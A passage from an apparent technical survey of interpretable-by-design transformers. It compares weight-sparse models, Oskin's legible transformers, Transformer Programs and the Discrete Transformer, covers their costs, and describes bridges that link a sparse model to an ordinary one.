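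With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, but nobody had yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this with better training methods and software, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

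### Readable units and scattered concepts

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, constrains the operations instead of the connections. Each MLP unit in his language models first computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from the residual stream $x$:

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x).$$

It then outputs either $AB$ or $A(1-B)$. If $A$ and $B$ are close to 0 or 1, these outputs mean "A and B" and "A and not B". The attention layers use similar operations.

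To keep the values near 0 and 1, Oskin added a penalty of $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, and this nearly ruined the model. The average penalty equals

$$\mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $v$. A value that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. A value stuck at 0 also has a penalty of 0, although it carries no information. Training drove most values to such constants, and only 2 percent of those in the MLP layers stayed both decisive and responsive to the input. A further penalty on values that hardly vary, together with the option for each unit to blend in an ordinary activation function, raised this share to 78 percent. The resulting model, with 125 million parameters, was about as good at language as an ordinary one of the same size. Oskin trained each version only once.

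Making the operations readable did not give each concept its own unit. Switching off any single "A and B" unit had almost no effect, while switching off all of them raised the model's loss by 0.65 nats. To test how widely the computation was distributed, Oskin replaced one layer's "A and B" output with an approximation limited to a set number of directions. In the first layer, four directions restored 95 percent of the effect, because many units were near copies of one another. Near the end of the network, the approximation needed about 256.

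The number of units needed to detect a concept depended on the concept. One unit detected newlines as well as the best combination of units did, and digits were nearly as simple. But a signal for clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it. A program could represent each unit with a readable line, `h = a and not b`, but a reader would have to combine 21 of these lines to find the boundary signal. The definitions of `a` and `b` would also be long, since each is a weighted sum over all 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

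Oskin then penalized units for being active at the same time. The number of later units that read a given concept fell from about 21 to 1.4, and changing a concept meant editing one unit instead of a group of about 562. Scores on standard language tests did not fall. However, each unit now drew on about 15 inputs instead of two, and the share of decisive, responsive values fell to 62 percent. Oskin concludes that the penalty rearranged the circuits without concentrating abstract concepts in fewer units. He also suspects that a model without shared parts might handle new combinations of familiar ideas less well, but he did not test this.

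### What separate dimensions cost

The strictest designs forbid superposition, and the size of the residual stream shows how expensive that can be. A Transformer Program with $L$ layers of $H$ categorical heads needs

$$(2 + LH)\,k$$

dimensions, even without MLPs. With three layers, eight heads and eight values per variable, this comes to 208. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If every variable could hold any token, the same formula would give 7.3 million dimensions, compared with the 768 that GPT-2 uses.

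Friedman and colleagues avoided this growth when they trained a program to recognize names in news sentences. They represented each word with a few learned variables, each with 32 possible values. The program scored 76.1 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer, so the constraints need not hurt performance on small language tasks. But one value of one variable covered "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", among other words, so giving variables separate dimensions doesn't guarantee that a reader can interpret them.

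Numerical variables need much less width, since each takes one dimension. The Discrete Transformer therefore avoids most of the growth in width, but only for tasks whose intermediate results are numbers and whose rules fit short formulas.

| Design | What it removes | What can still get in the way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | overlap, and continuous values except in the final scores | long lists of rules | poor accuracy on longer inputs and larger vocabularies |
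| Discrete Transformer | overlap, and functions of many variables | formulas that fit the data but not the neurons | whole-input computations may need many layers |
| Weight-sparse transformers | most connections and much of the overlap | continuous values and some spread-out concepts | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Legible transformers | in-between values in most MLP units | concepts spread over many units | loss of shared parts if units must act independently |

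### The program of a different network

All four designs change the network before or during training, so the programs describe the changed networks. An ordinary network trained on the same task may use other steps. Zhang and colleagues showed how easily the steps can change when they trained networks to output the larger of the last two numbers. Their usual network computed $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, while a version without MLPs learned to fetch the larger number with an attention head. Both programs are correct, but neither shows which method an ordinary transformer has learned.

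Adding the constraints after training also doesn't generally work. Setting every weak connection in an ordinary model to zero would usually break the model, because its training never required it to work without them. One could instead train a constrained network to imitate the ordinary one, but matching its outputs would not ensure that the new network computed them by the same steps.

Gao and colleagues tried to match the steps of the computation as well. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model and connected the two with *bridges*, which translate activations in both directions before every attention and MLP layer. The bridges were trained to translate accurately, and the pair was trained to give the ordinary model's predictions even when a computation began in one model and continued in the other.

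Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on an ordinary model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a dimension that recorded the type of quotation mark, and they changed its value from double to single. When they carried this change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a dimension that distinguished `while True` from `return True` had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two models share some variables, but Gao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and did not translate a whole circuit.

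Bridges also don't remove the extra compute that sparsity requires, because a sparse partner for a leading language model would have to reproduce everything that model does. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training such partners only on narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception or refusing requests.
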